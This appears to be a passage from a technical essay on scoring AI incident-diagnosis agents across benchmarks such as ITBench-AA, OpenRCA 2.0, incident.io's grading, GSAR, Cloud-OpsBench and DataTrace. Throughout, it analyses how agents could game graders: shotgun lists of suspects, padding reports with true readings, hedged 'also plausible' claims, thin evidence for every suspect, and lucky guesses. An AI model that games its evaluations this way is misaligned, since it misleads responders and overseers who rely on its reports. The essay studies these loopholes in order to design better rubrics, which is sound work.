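Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the benchmark appeared in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, at 56.2%. Longer investigations did not reliably improve scores. In May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM say models that investigate too long tend to add false causes, including symptoms that appeared at the same time and the software that injected the fault.

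That last item is debatable. The injector started the failure, so an agent that names it is right about the test, though not about the incident the test imitates. The agent gets a lower score because of a convention about where the causal chain should begin, so the score is weak evidence of whether the agent was guessing.

### When two causes are real

A rule that discourages guesses can also discourage a complete answer. The next table covers a case in which payment and cart both started the incident, independently of each other.

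| Services blamed | Any match | F1 | F-score, β = 0.5 | Precision at full recall | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment, cart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment, cart, shipping | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Payment, cart, shipping, currency | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0 |

Any-match scoring gives no extra credit for finding the second cause. The F-score with β = 0.5, which worked well for penalizing the extra guess in the previous table, deducts only 0.17 for missing a real cause. Exact-set scoring gives a report that found one of two causes the same score as a report that found none.

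These differences affect how sure an agent should be before it names a second cause. Suppose it is certain about payment and thinks there is some chance that cart contributed too. Under F1 or exact-set scoring, naming cart raises the expected score if that chance is above 50%. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 73%. Under precision at full recall, which ITBench-AA uses, it is only 33%, because a report that misses a real cause scores zero. ITBench-AA's rule is therefore strict about rival guesses at a single cause but fairly lenient about a suspected second cause. That looks like a good combination, especially since SREGym's agents tended to name too few causes when two faults interacted. Its weakness is that a report that found one of two causes scores the same as a report that found nothing.

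Deciding how many causes to name is hard even for methods with no reward to exploit. In *MATERO-RCA*, Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026) compared statistical methods on faults in industrial systems. CIRCA, an older method that ranks the candidates, put a true cause first in 59.8% of cases on average, and the set it reported was exactly right in 30.5%. When Tao and colleagues gave CIRCA the true number of causes, its exact-match rate rose to 54.1%. Their own method, which chooses the number itself, reached 94.3%. In seven of its nine errors, it named every true cause and one neighbour of a true cause. An engineer could work with such a report, but exact-set scoring gives it 0.

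### The gap in OpenRCA 2.0

The choice of scoring rule greatly affects how capable today's agents appear. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 incidents in June 2026. On average, the models recovered the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases, but identified at least one correct service in 76.0%.

Any-match scoring would therefore credit more than three and a half times as many answers as a strict rule. The 55-point gap comes from reports that added a false service, missed a true one, or did both, so it measures how much credit any-match scoring would give to overlong or incomplete answers. It doesn't show that the models were gaming the score, since an honest agent might name two services because it was unsure between them, or stop after finding the first of two faults. Any-match scoring would still be a worry for training, because removing a false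 name from a report could never raise its reward.

Fang and colleagues also checked whether the agent could connect the service it blamed to the symptom. They had injected the faults themselves, so they could start from the known cause and verify each step by which the failure spread. In 61.5% of cases, agents named a correct service and supported it with a verified causal path. In another 14.5% of cases, about a fifth of those with a correct service, they named the service but did not correctly explain how it led to the symptom.

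Scoring a failure's path can increase the penalty for a shotgun report. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculated one F1 score for the services on the path and another for the directed links between them. In the 5,000 runs they analysed, agents had more trouble with the links than with the services, even when they had correctly identified the origin.

Suppose the failure in the checkout example travels from the faulty service to checkout and then to the website. Each report lists a link to checkout from every service it blames, plus the link from checkout to the website. The expected F1 for links is 0.70 with one suspect, 0.66 with two and 0.54 with four. Naming one service therefore scores highest here, whereas F1 on the blamed services is highest with two. But a report that names one wrong service still scores 0.50, because the link from checkout to the website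 is correct whichever service started the failure.

The agent may also know these links before it investigates. Lu and colleagues have it report the path in a final summary and don't require a query to support each link, so it could take many of them from a diagram of the system. Some graders go further and require evidence for each claim.

### Incidents that never happened

*ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) requires agents to identify every root cause. Its 1,079 tasks are built on an online shop with 19 services, and agents can consult the source code as well as the monitoring data. At medium difficulty, the best of five models identified every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. When the opening report was as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best model did so in 10%.

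Requiring a report to find every cause does not by itself discourage extra names. In the failed checkout, the four-name report would meet that requirement 90% of the time. Gong and colleagues also measured how often a model proposed an implausible root cause, and the weakest model did so in roughly 40% of investigations. This measure should catch names picked at random from a system diagram. It is less likely to catch shipping and currency, which are plausible causes even though neither caused the failure. Traversal, the company behind the benchmark, sells an incident agent, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that better models alone won't solve the problem.

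Some of the tasks contain no fault at all. These control tasks test something that the other scores can't, because in an ordinary task the true set always has at least one member for a long list to hit. In a control task the true set is empty. Every name is false, and a list of ten has no better chance than a list of one. The only correct answer is that nothing is wrong, which neither F1 nor any-match scoring rewards in the other tasks. (A grader that normally gives an empty report an F-score of 0 needs a special rule that gives it full marks here.)

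Control tasks, which contain no fault, need a separate score. In a benchmark where one task in ten is a control and the rest resemble the failed checkout, an agent that blames four services every time would average 0.81 under any-match scoring. An agent that recognises the healthy systems and otherwise blames only the most likely service would average 0.46. The combined score doesn't show that the first agent fails every control task. Even with a separate score, an agent could learn to recognise healthy systems and still write shotgun reports about broken ones.

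Some current agents do have this weakness. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, tested agents on a system with no active fault. Without the product, Codex reported a nonexistent incident 67% of the time, as did the agent HolmesGPT when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Claude Code and HolmesGPT running on Gemini Pro 3 never did. The difference between the two HolmesGPT results suggests that the choice of model matters, but one vendor's test is weak evidence for ranking models.

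Two benchmarks for computer networks require the agent to state whether an anomaly exists. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) includes healthy networks and gives agents unreliable reports from users. NIKA scores the named causes separately with F1. In *SADE*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that follows a fixed troubleshooting procedure. On 523 NIKA incidents, it correctly judged whether an anomaly existed 85% of the time and had an F1 of 0.77 for the causes.

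Tseng and colleagues also found that NIKA sometimes recorded a fault that its software had failed to inject. The network is then healthy but the ground truth lists a fault, so an agent that correctly reports no fault is marked wrong, while one that guesses causes can get credit. Under NIKA's standard injection, the judge gave the lowest score to 17 of the agent's 39 development runs. Once Tseng and colleagues made sure that every fault was present, it gave all 39 the highest score. They considered it impractical to check all 523 test incidents by hand, so some of those may still record faults that were never injected.

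## incident.io: grading a diagnosis by what a responder would do with it

SREGym and ITBench compare a diagnosis with a record of the fault. The company incident.io, which sells incident-management software, instead asks what would have happened to an engineer who believed the diagnosis. When a team declares an incident, the company's agent, Investigations, investigates and posts a short summary in the team's chat channel of what is going wrong, what probably caused it and what to do next. In *Introducing Investigations, powered by Nexus*, Hamilton (2026) admits that an early version could be right about one incident and "confidently wrong" about the next.

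incident.io grades a diagnosis after the incident has closed. An automatic judge works out where a responder would have ended up by acting on the headline diagnosis during the incident, and compares that with what actually needed fixing. The company gives no grade if nobody established the cause, or if the responders found it before the agent had a hypothesis.

The last column of the table applies the four grades to the failed checkout, assuming the payment service had the wrong network port.

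| Grade | Question behind it | Headline that would get this grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Did it point at the right part of the system? (No) | Cart has run out of memory |
| 35% | Would acting on it move the responder toward the fix? (No) | Payment has run out of memory |
| 65% | Is anything still missing? (Yes) | Payment's network settings are wrong |
| 100% | Is anything still missing? (No, and the ground truth rules out nothing in it) | Payment has a wrong port |

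The step from 35% to 65% matters most. A diagnosis scored at 65% leads the responder to the fix once they find one more piece, while one scored at 35% leads them to do work that could not have ended the incident, such as giving the payment service more memory. A wrong file name or a clumsy suggested repair does not lower the score if the diagnosed cause is right.

This rule discourages vague wording. A judge that searches a report for a match may accept "a degraded dependency in the checkout path", but a responder who reads it still doesn't know what to do. The grade for this vague headline depends on how large a "part of the system" is. If each service is a separate part, the vague headline gets 0%, while a headline that names payment has an expected grade of 40%. If all of checkout's dependencies form one part, the vague headline gets 35%, but so does a headline that blames the wrong service.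 Naming payment then has an expected grade of 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 35%, or 61%. Naming payment has the higher expected grade in both cases, provided the judge draws the boundary in the same place for both headlines.

A headline can still express doubt. In one of incident.io's example summaries, the agent links a busy Redis database "plausibly" to one worker process and suggests comparing two sets of measurements before limiting that worker's load. A responder can act on this tentative diagnosis, and a judge can grade it.

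### Four suspects in the headline

incident.io's documentation does not state how a headline with several causes is graded. The table shows the expected grade of the four-name shotgun report, which includes the true cause 90% of the time, under four possible rules. It assumes that the agent knows the fault is a wrong port and that each service counts as a separate part of the system. The focused report's expected grade is 40% throughout.

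| How the judge treats the list | Grade if the list includes the true cause | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct name is enough | 100% | 90% |
| The responder reaches the fix after some detours | 65% | 58.5% |
| The list sends the responder to do useless work | 35% | 31.5% |
| Only the first name counts | 100% if payment is the cause, otherwise 0% | 40% |

The shotgun report scores higher than the focused one if the judge gives a list containing the true cause more than about 44%. That threshold lies between two of the company's grades, so the incentive to write shotgun reports depends on which grade the judge chooses, without guidance. The scale has no obvious grade for a diagnosis that includes too much, because 65% is meant for an incomplete one.

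Acting on a list can also be easy. A team with four engineers could check all four services at once, much as Stratus could try four repairs in a row. Counting the time lost would separate good lists from bad ones. incident.io's buyer's guide, *AI Root Cause Analysis* (2026), gives ten minutes as an example of the time an engineer spends ruling out a false lead. At ten minutes per healthy service, a responder who checks the list from most to least likely loses 12.5 minutes on average. That average includes the 40 minutes lost when the true cause isn't on the list. Checking the same four services in reverse order raises the average to 22.5 minutes.

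### Precision and recall of the findings

Below the headline, the agent lists its findings, which are specific claims with evidence attached. One might be that a recent deployment introduced a query that locks the orders table. The company compares these with the findings that responders established. In its example for precision, an investigation lists four findings and three are real, which gives 75%. In its example for recall, five findings mattered and the investigation found three, which gives 60%. Together they produce

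F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

incident.io itself warns that an investigation listing every possible factor will have high recall and low precision, because it buries the real findings in noise. Suppose the agent in this example adds six weak findings and one turns out to be real. Recall rises to 80%, but precision falls to 40% and F1 to 0.53.

The buyer's guide goes further and tells engineers to prefer precision. It recommends precision above 80% and recall of about 60%, reasoning that a false lead wastes time during an outage, while a missed cause leaves the team no worse off than without the tool. According to the guide, engineers will switch off an agent that suggests 15 causes but will use one that suggests three relevant ones. The guide is a vendor's sales material and cites no experiment for these numbers, though its reasoning is plausible. F1 doesn't reflect this preference.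 An investigation with 60% precision and 75% recall would also score 0.67, while an F-score with β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight, would give it 0.63 and the original 0.71.

### When the record is silent

A claim counts against an investigation only if the ground truth rules it out, not if the record omits it. The company reasons that people sometimes stop investigating once they have restored service, so the recorded cause may be incomplete.

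An incident at Datadog shows why this is fair. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford describe an alert about programs that kept crashing. An early version of Datadog's agent blamed a memory shortage. A later version found that unusually large messages had used up the memory. A responder who ended such an incident by raising the memory limit might record only the shortage. A strict judge would then mark the large messages as unsupported and prefer the shallower report. An agent trained on those verdicts would learn to investigate no further than the responders had.

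Records can also be thin for less practical reasons. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about running large websites, describes engineers who settle for a simple cause and a simple remedy because they are uncomfortable discussing failure and want the investigation to end.

But the same rule allows padding. Responders write down what was broken and seldom list everything that was healthy. If the record reads "payment had a wrong port; correcting it restored checkout", an agent could add that a slow cart service also made things worse. Nobody examined the cart service, so nothing in the record rules the claim out, and the headline can still get 100%.

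The size of this opening depends on how complete the records are. Suppose a rubric deducts c for a false cause, but only when the record rules that cause out, which happens with probability r. The average deduction is then rc, and the break-even probability for naming a cause falls from c ÷ (1 + c) to

rc ÷ (1 + rc)

At c = 1, the threshold is 50% if the record is complete. If the record rules out only one false cause in ten, the threshold is 9%, and every service on the shotgun list is worth naming.

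The benefit of the doubt could weaken precision in the same way, although incident.io doesn't say whether it applies there. An investigation might make 14 findings, of which three are real, one is ruled out by the record and ten don't appear in it. Its precision would be 21% if the judge counted those ten as wrong and 75% if the judge ignored them.

Datadog tries to fill the gaps in its records instead. Barton says its agent starts from customers' feedback about the true cause, gathers related signals and builds a causal chain from the alert back to that cause. People review the records that the system has low confidence in. Barton reports that the quality of the recorded causes rose by roughly 30%. A fuller record lets a judge be stricter without marking down a deeper answer. But the agent helps write the answers that Datadog later grades it against, so a contributing factor that it habitually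 and wrongly adds could end up in the ground truth. Datadog has compared the generated causes with human judgments, which should catch some of these errors.

### Several causes or several guesses

The main objection to penalizing extra causes is that serious failures usually have more than one. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short 1998 treatise on accidents and patient safety, Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. Hospitals, power stations and transport networks have many layers of defence, including backup equipment, training and procedures, which stop most single faults. An accident needs several small faults at once, each of them necessary but sufficient only in combination. Cook argues that picking one as the root cause satisfies a social need to blame something specific and reflects no technical understanding of the failure. Kitchen Soap's post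 applies the argument to websites.

Suppose the checkout failed because a deployment gave payment the wrong port, no test caught the mistake, and checkout had no fallback for when payment stopped responding. Fixing any one of these problems would have let customers keep buying. If the ground truth lists only the port and the rubric deducts a full point for each extra cause, a report listing all three causes scores −1 and a report listing only the port scores 1. The first report is much more useful. Cook argues that an identical accident is unlikely because the mixture of flaws in a system keeps changing, but the missing test could let through a different mistake next week.

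This is a good argument against a ground truth that lists only one cause, and against any penalty that treats every unlisted cause as false, but it doesn't justify a shotgun diagnosis. If each contributing cause was necessary, a judge can check whether the incident would still have happened without each cause the diagnosis names. The missing test passes this check, but a healthy shipping service fails it, as does a real flaw that had nothing to do with this outage. Excluding unrelated flaws matters because Cook also holds that complex systems always contain many flaws, so a diligent agent can always find more real ones to list.

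The causes listed in the two reports also relate to each other differently. The port, the missing test and the missing fallback caused the failure together, so the agent is claiming all three. The four services on the shotgun list are alternatives, and the agent believes only one of them is to blame. A list that doesn't say whether its entries are joint causes or alternatives can receive credit on either reading.

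Telling a contributing factor from the actual defect is hard even for people who know the answer. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, two engineers who knew the fix for each of 12 incidents rated three hypotheses per incident. On their five-point scale, a 4 or 5 meant the hypothesis named the defect, and a 3 meant it named a real contributing factor or the correct subsystem. One engineer gave at least one hypothesis a 4 or higher in nine incidents, the other in only four. The more lenient engineer accepted everything the stricter one did, so they mainly differed over where to draw the line. A penalty for extra causes would also depend on where graders draw that line.

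An agent may also list alternatives because it is uncertain. If it gives payment a 40% chance of being the cause and cart 25%, naming only payment would mislead its readers. Discouraging alternatives might also make the investigation worse. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites an analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnostic runs in which fixing on one hypothesis was among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis. A penalty on the report needn't narrow the search, since an agent can investigate ten hypotheses and report two, but training could easily discourage investigating alternatives as well as reporting them.

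### One leading cause, with labelled alternatives

The best reply to both objections is a report that commits to one leading cause, lists contributing causes separately, and gives each alternative a probability. Investigations already does part of this. incident.io's *How investigations work* sets out five levels of conviction, from speculation up to proof, where logs or measurements have confirmed the hypothesis and the agent has ruled out the alternatives. A separate flag marks a hypothesis when another is just as likely. These labels help a responder decide how much to check, but by the company's description, a correct headline gets the same accuracy grade whether the agent called it speculation or proof.

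Medical benchmarks show how to grade alternatives without encouraging long lists. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested models on blood cancer cases and scored the working diagnosis separately from the alternatives. If the reference answer has N alternatives, only the model's best N count, and the model loses a point for each alternative beyond ten or 2N, whichever is larger. With five in the reference, a model can list ten, have its best five counted, and lose no points for the others. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) is stricter, allowing at most seven diagnoses per attempt and measuring what share of them appear in the reference. Neither method checks whether a model distinguished its likely alternatives from its unlikely ones.

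A proper scoring rule does check this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines it as a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score, a common example, squares the difference between each candidate's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the candidate was the cause and 0 if it wasn't. The table adds up these squares for the failed checkout, counting the remaining services as one candidate, and a lower total is better.

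| Report | Payment | Cart | Shipping | Currency | Others | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest probabilities | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 0.74 |
| Four equal suspects | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0.80 |
| No suspects | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Certain about payment | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Nearly certain about all four | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 2.62 |

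The honest report does best, and the blank one does worse than honest uncertainty but better than false certainty. Further investigation also lowers the expected penalty. If new evidence raised the probability of payment to 90% and left 5%, 3%, 1% and 1% for the rest, the honest report's expected penalty would fall to 0.19. The weakness is that the honest report beats the four equal suspects by only a small margin, which a noisy judge could easily hide.

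It is an open question whether a model can state calibrated probabilities. *PACE-LM* (2023), an early attempt for cloud incidents, had a language model weigh the evidence from past incidents before rating a proposed cause, and obtained well-calibrated scores. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* treats the models' own confidence figures as unreliable. Instead, it has a separate model compare the hypotheses, and it favors those that several agents reached independently.

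Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three different answers, each with a probability. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. On medical diagnosis, the model's confidence that its list contained a correct answer differed from how often it did by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model trained without the Brier penalty. On trivia questions with key information removed, the penalty reduced the gap only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model strongly tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. An incident agent that did the same would assign no probability to causes outside its list.

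Their reward would also need changing before anyone used it for diagnoses that vary in length. It gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the list, which is safe only because every list has three entries. If the agent in the checkout example could choose the length and reported honest probabilities, its expected reward would be 0.16 for naming payment alone and 0.74 for naming all four services. Training on lists also made the first answer less accurate, which a responder who acts on the headline would notice. On the medical questions, the first answer was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one answer with a probability.

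A rubric for this kind of report would need a separate field for the leading cause, so that listing more causes doesn't earn more credit for it. incident.io's test would suit that field. The report would have to mark every other cause as a contributor or an alternative. The probabilities of the leading cause, its alternatives and "something else" should add up to 100%, while each contributor needs its own probability because several can be true at once. The judge would match the causes to the ground truth, and a program could do the arithmetic. You can't tell from one incident whether 40% was the right probability, so the scores would mean little unless averaged over many incidents.

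The ground truth would also have to settle whether each scored cause was involved, and here the benefit of the doubt does real damage. If the judge skips false causes whenever the record is silent but always counts true ones, the Brier score stops rewarding honesty. For a cause with probability p, the stated probability that minimizes the expected penalty becomes

p ÷ (p + r(1 − p))

where r is again the chance that the record rules out a false cause. At r = 0.2, an agent that thinks cart has a 25% chance of being the cause does best by reporting 62.5%. The remedy is to decide which components the record can settle before reading the agent's report, and to score only those. Benchmarks that inject their own faults can usually settle every component, but a company grading real incidents would have to leave some of them out.

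## GSAR, Cloud-OpsBench and DataTrace: requiring evidence for each claim

When nothing in the record addresses a claim, incident.io's judge does not count it against the agent. A grader can do the opposite and give credit only for grounded claims, which are claims that the agent's own evidence supports. A lucky entry in a list then earns little. Suppose a true cause earns 1 only if the judge also accepts the evidence for it, which happens with probability q, and each false cause costs c. Naming a candidate whose probability is p then raises the expected score when

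p > c ÷ (q + c)

At c = 0.25, the threshold is 20% if the judge accepts any evidence (q = 1), as in the earlier break-even rule. It rises to 33% at q = 0.5 and 71% at q = 0.1. In the failed checkout, an agent with solid evidence about payment and almost none about cart should therefore name only payment.

### How GSAR scores a report

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a method from Oracle for checking an incident report before anyone acts on it. Specialist agents investigate the databases, the network and other parts of a system, and another agent combines their findings into one report. A judge then compares the report with the raw evidence. The method needs no ground truth, so it can work during an incident.

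The judge splits the report into claims that each state one thing, and labels each claim with its type of evidence. It then sorts the claims into four categories. A grounded claim has evidence supporting it, a contradicted claim has evidence against it, and an ungrounded claim has no evidence. A complementary claim adds another perspective that doesn't conflict with the rest. The table shows Kamelhar's worked example.

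| Claim | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use on one machine reached 97% at 14:02 | grounded | 1.00 |
| The request rate dropped at the same time | grounded | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely reason | ungrounded | 0.60 |
| A regional network event is also plausible | complementary | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | contradicted | 0.60 |

The weights depend on the type of evidence. A direct match with a tool's output has a weight of 1.00 and an inference has 0.60. If G, U, X and K are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, then

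score = (G + K) ÷ (G + U + ρX + K)

Kamelhar sets ρ, the penalty for contradictions, to 0.5. The example report scores 2.80 ÷ 3.70, or 0.76. The system sends a report on if it scores 0.80 or above. It rewrites the summary without collecting more evidence if the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, and investigates further, at most twice, if the score is below 0.65. The example report therefore gets a rewrite, and dropping its ungrounded and contradicted claims would raise its score to 1.

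Two of these choices are odd if the goal is to discourage shotgun diagnoses. With ρ at 0.5, a claim that the evidence contradicts counts half as much against the score as one with no evidence either way. The "also plausible" claim also earns credit, although nothing in the example suggests that a network event took place. Without that claim, the score would be 0.68.

### Four suspects under GSAR

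The next table applies the formula to the failed checkout, using invented claim counts. Every report contains three direct tool readings about payment and a supported conclusion that payment's wrong port caused the failure, with a total weight of 3.6. Each conclusion that blames another service has a weight of 0.60.

| What the report adds about cart, shipping and currency | Calculation | Score | Decision |
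|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 ÷ 3.6 | 1.00 | send |
| Blames all three without evidence | 3.6 ÷ 5.4 | 0.67 | rewrite |
| Blames all three against the evidence | 3.6 ÷ 4.5 | 0.80 | send |
| Calls each one "also plausible" | 6.15 ÷ 6.15 | 1.00 | send |
| Blames all three without evidence and adds six true readings | 9.6 ÷ 11.4 | 0.84 | send |

GSAR catches the plain shotgun report, but three small changes let it pass. The last, adding true readings, is the most worrying because a monitored system has an almost endless supply of them. Three true readings are enough to offset one unsupported guess and keep a report above 0.80. A report that lists only true readings and names no cause scores 1.

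Scoring only the statements about causes would stop padding from raising the score. The plain shotgun report would get 0.6 ÷ 2.4, or 0.25, however many readings it added. The grader would also need to raise ρ and stop giving credit for alternatives that have no evidence.

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for contradictions. Its system splits each hypothesis into claims, has expert agents mark every claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and ranks the hypotheses by support minus contradiction. A contradiction therefore lowers a hypothesis's score as much as support raises it, and a suspect with no evidence gains nothing. Because the ranking uses a sum, a hypothesis can still rise by having more claims that are easy to support.

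On 66 real incidents, a judge gave the system's answers an average score of 57.7, compared with 51.0 without this step. Bi and colleagues also scored the quality of the reasoning, which rose from 44.0 to 50.5 with the step. They did not test hypotheses written to collect support.

### Summaries that overreached

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a collection of statements that people have checked against Wikipedia, rather than on incidents. To imitate faulty reports, Kamelhar had a model write summaries that each contained a supported claim, a plausible but unsupported inference, and a confident claim that went beyond the evidence. In runs of 1,000 summaries, 63% scored at least 0.80 when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but only 12% did when Claude Opus 4.7 was, so the strictness of a fixed pass mark depends heavily on the judge.

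Opus 4.7 also graded 50 of the summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged, and gave them an average of 1.5 out of 5. Summaries with higher GSAR scores tended, if anything, to get lower grades (correlation −0.24, with an uncertainty range that just includes zero). Kamelhar found that GPT-5.4 often gave credit for statements that something was absent from the sources, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications. An incident agent could pad a report in the same way, with lines such as "payment's logs show no memory errors".

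The complementary category also let unsupported statements through. In a test on 200 single statements, Opus 4.7 gave this label to 44% of statements that FEVER's annotators had marked as lacking enough information. Removing the category cut the number that passed from 100 to 18. Kamelhar presents this drop as evidence that the category is useful, but for a grader worried about hedging, the category looks more like a loophole.

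The model that wrote the summaries was told to overreach but had no incentive to score well, so these results probably understate what a policy could learn to do. Kamelhar proposes using the score as a training reward but did not try it.

### Cloud-OpsBench: a correct diagnosis with a missing check

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the agent looked at, whereas GSAR's judge starts from what the report claims. The benchmark, first posted in March 2026, now has 754 faults in an online shop and a train-ticket service. The researchers created each fault on a live cluster and saved the system's responses to diagnostic queries, so every agent can investigate the same incident. The agent's final answer must be one component and one fault type, so it can't list several possible causes.

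Two measures assess the answer and the investigation separately. Joint RCA Accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent correctly identifies both the component and the fault type. Evidence Closure Rate is the share in which it collects a complete set of the required evidence, whether or not its answer is right.

A Kubernetes Service sends traffic only to pods whose labels match its selector. In one case, the currency service's selector required a label that its pods lacked. To collect a complete set of evidence, the agent must find that the Service has no pods to send traffic to. It must also either retrieve the application's configuration, which shows the selector and the pods' labels, or look up the two separately. A program checks these conditions against the results of the agent's queries, so the agent cannot earn evidence credit for anything it writes.

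GPT-5 was correct in 68% of cases on each application. In 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases, it was correct with incomplete evidence. That is nearly half of its correct diagnoses. (OpenRCA 2.0 has a similar gap, between naming a faulty service and explaining how it led to the symptom.)

Wang and colleagues describe three cases in which an agent named the right component and fault but got 0 for evidence closure. The last column shows Milestone Coverage, a separate score that gives partial credit for the evidence an agent collected.

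| What the agent saw | What it did not check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A shipping Service with no pods, looking for the label "shipping_service" | The pods' actual label, "shippingservice" | 0.75 |
| A login service that could not reach its database on port 34001 | The port the database really used, 3306 | 0.75 |
| A product catalogue whose slowest tenth of requests went from taking over 2 milliseconds to over 4 seconds | The source code, which contained a three-second pause | 0.33 |

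The first two agents had good reasons for their answers, and the third had much weaker ones, because many faults can slow a service down. Closure gives all three the same score.

To see how many of these diagnoses were guesses, Wang and colleagues read 100 correct runs with incomplete evidence, from three models. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a telling log message or event without checking the setting behind it. In 22%, the evidence left other causes open. In the remaining 5%, the agent had established the cause through evidence that the benchmark didn't list. So only about a fifth look like guesses. Wang and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that engineers should verify a faulty setting before changing it.

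Unnecessary queries don't lower either the coverage score or closure, so a reward based on closure would favor agents that look at everything. A query limit reduces this problem. In the main experiments, agents had 20 steps, while an average shop case has 599 saved responses. Searching more widely can also be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues ran the same model in Codex and in a simpler agent, with a limit of 50 queries. Codex made about 12 queries per shop case and had a closure rate of 83% and an accuracy of 86%. The simpler agent made seven queries per case and had a closure rate of 68% and an accuracy of 81%. Wang and colleagues did not train agents on these measures or test any designed to raise them.

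### DataTrace: what counts as a lucky guess

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), posted in November 2026 for a 2027 conference, applies the idea to data pipelines instead of online services. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw records into tables and reports. In the paper's running example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an early step used the previous day's exchange rates. The evidence path runs through the tables for exchange rates, payments and revenue. Evidence recall is the share of objects on this path that the agent inspected, and evidence precision is the share of inspected objects that are on it.

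A diagnosis is a lucky guess if it names the right cause but has an evidence recall below 0.5. An agent that correctly blames the exchange rates after covering only one of the three tables has a recall of 0.33, so its diagnosis counts as a lucky guess.

Seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of runs on average. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was correct in 68.8% of runs and correct with enough evidence in 58.6%.

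"Lucky" is a harsh word for many of these answers. All 75 lucky guesses came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failing test. When the data was wrong but nothing had failed, all 105 correct answers had enough evidence. In an earlier pilot, some faults renamed a column, and the resulting error message named that column. GPT-5 diagnosed these faults correctly every time, and 92% of its runs on them counted as lucky. An engineer reading the same message would probably reach the same conclusion just as quickly. On a wider set of faults, hiding the logs and describing the symptom only in general terms cut GPT-5 mini's lucky guesses from 15% of runs to none, but its accuracy also fell from 35% to 10%.

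### Training with the evidence signal

Kwok and colleagues then used evidence recall in training, which makes their experiment the most relevant one here. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B with group relative policy optimization, using a reward that favored correct answers with higher evidence recall. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on fixed sets of past investigations. The table shows the results on about 500 tasks not used in training.

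| Training | Correct cause | Correct answers that were lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Imitating reference investigations | 17.1% | 52.1% |
| Imitation weighted by reward | 22.7% | 46.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with evidence recall | 36.7% | 5.4% |

Reinforcement learning improved both the answers and the evidence for them, while imitation made both worse. Kwok and colleagues suggest that imitation failed because a correct answer gets the same label whether or not the investigation supported it.

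The evidence reward may not explain all of the improvement, because training with a reward for correct answers alone also cut the share of lucky guesses on the renamed-column faults, from 62% to 29%. Further training runs, in which a second program kept choosing tasks that exposed the model's lucky guesses, had less effect on the benchmark's fixed set of tasks. Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger model, went from 58.6% to 60.6% correct, and its share of lucky guesses fell only from 13.3% to 13.0%.

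The experiment also provides little information about shotgun diagnoses, because the agent could submit only one cause and a program scored the evidence. A policy that writes free-text reports for a judge has more ways to gain credit.

### Evidence for every suspect

An agent can get around an evidence requirement by collecting some evidence on each candidate. In the failed checkout, it might find a brief restart in cart, a slow request in shipping and a warning in currency's log. If the judge accepts these as support, q returns to 1 and the threshold for naming a cause at c = 0.25 falls from 71% back to 20%, so cart is worth naming again. The evidence requirement makes the shotgun report more work to produce, but only the penalty for false causes still discourages it.

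Evidence precision is a flawed remedy because it can penalize thorough investigation. Suppose the evidence path consists of payment, checkout and the website. An agent that inspects only these has a precision of 1. One that also inspects cart, shipping and currency before correctly blaming payment has a precision of 0.5, even though it investigated better by ruling out the alternatives. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It is safer to penalize false causes in the report and, if queries use many resources, to penalize that use separately.

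An agent can cite real anomalies as evidence for a false cause. SREGym deliberately adds unrelated disturbances, and production systems also have many. Agents can even create anomalies themselves. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port, got a real failure, and treated it as a symptom of the incident.

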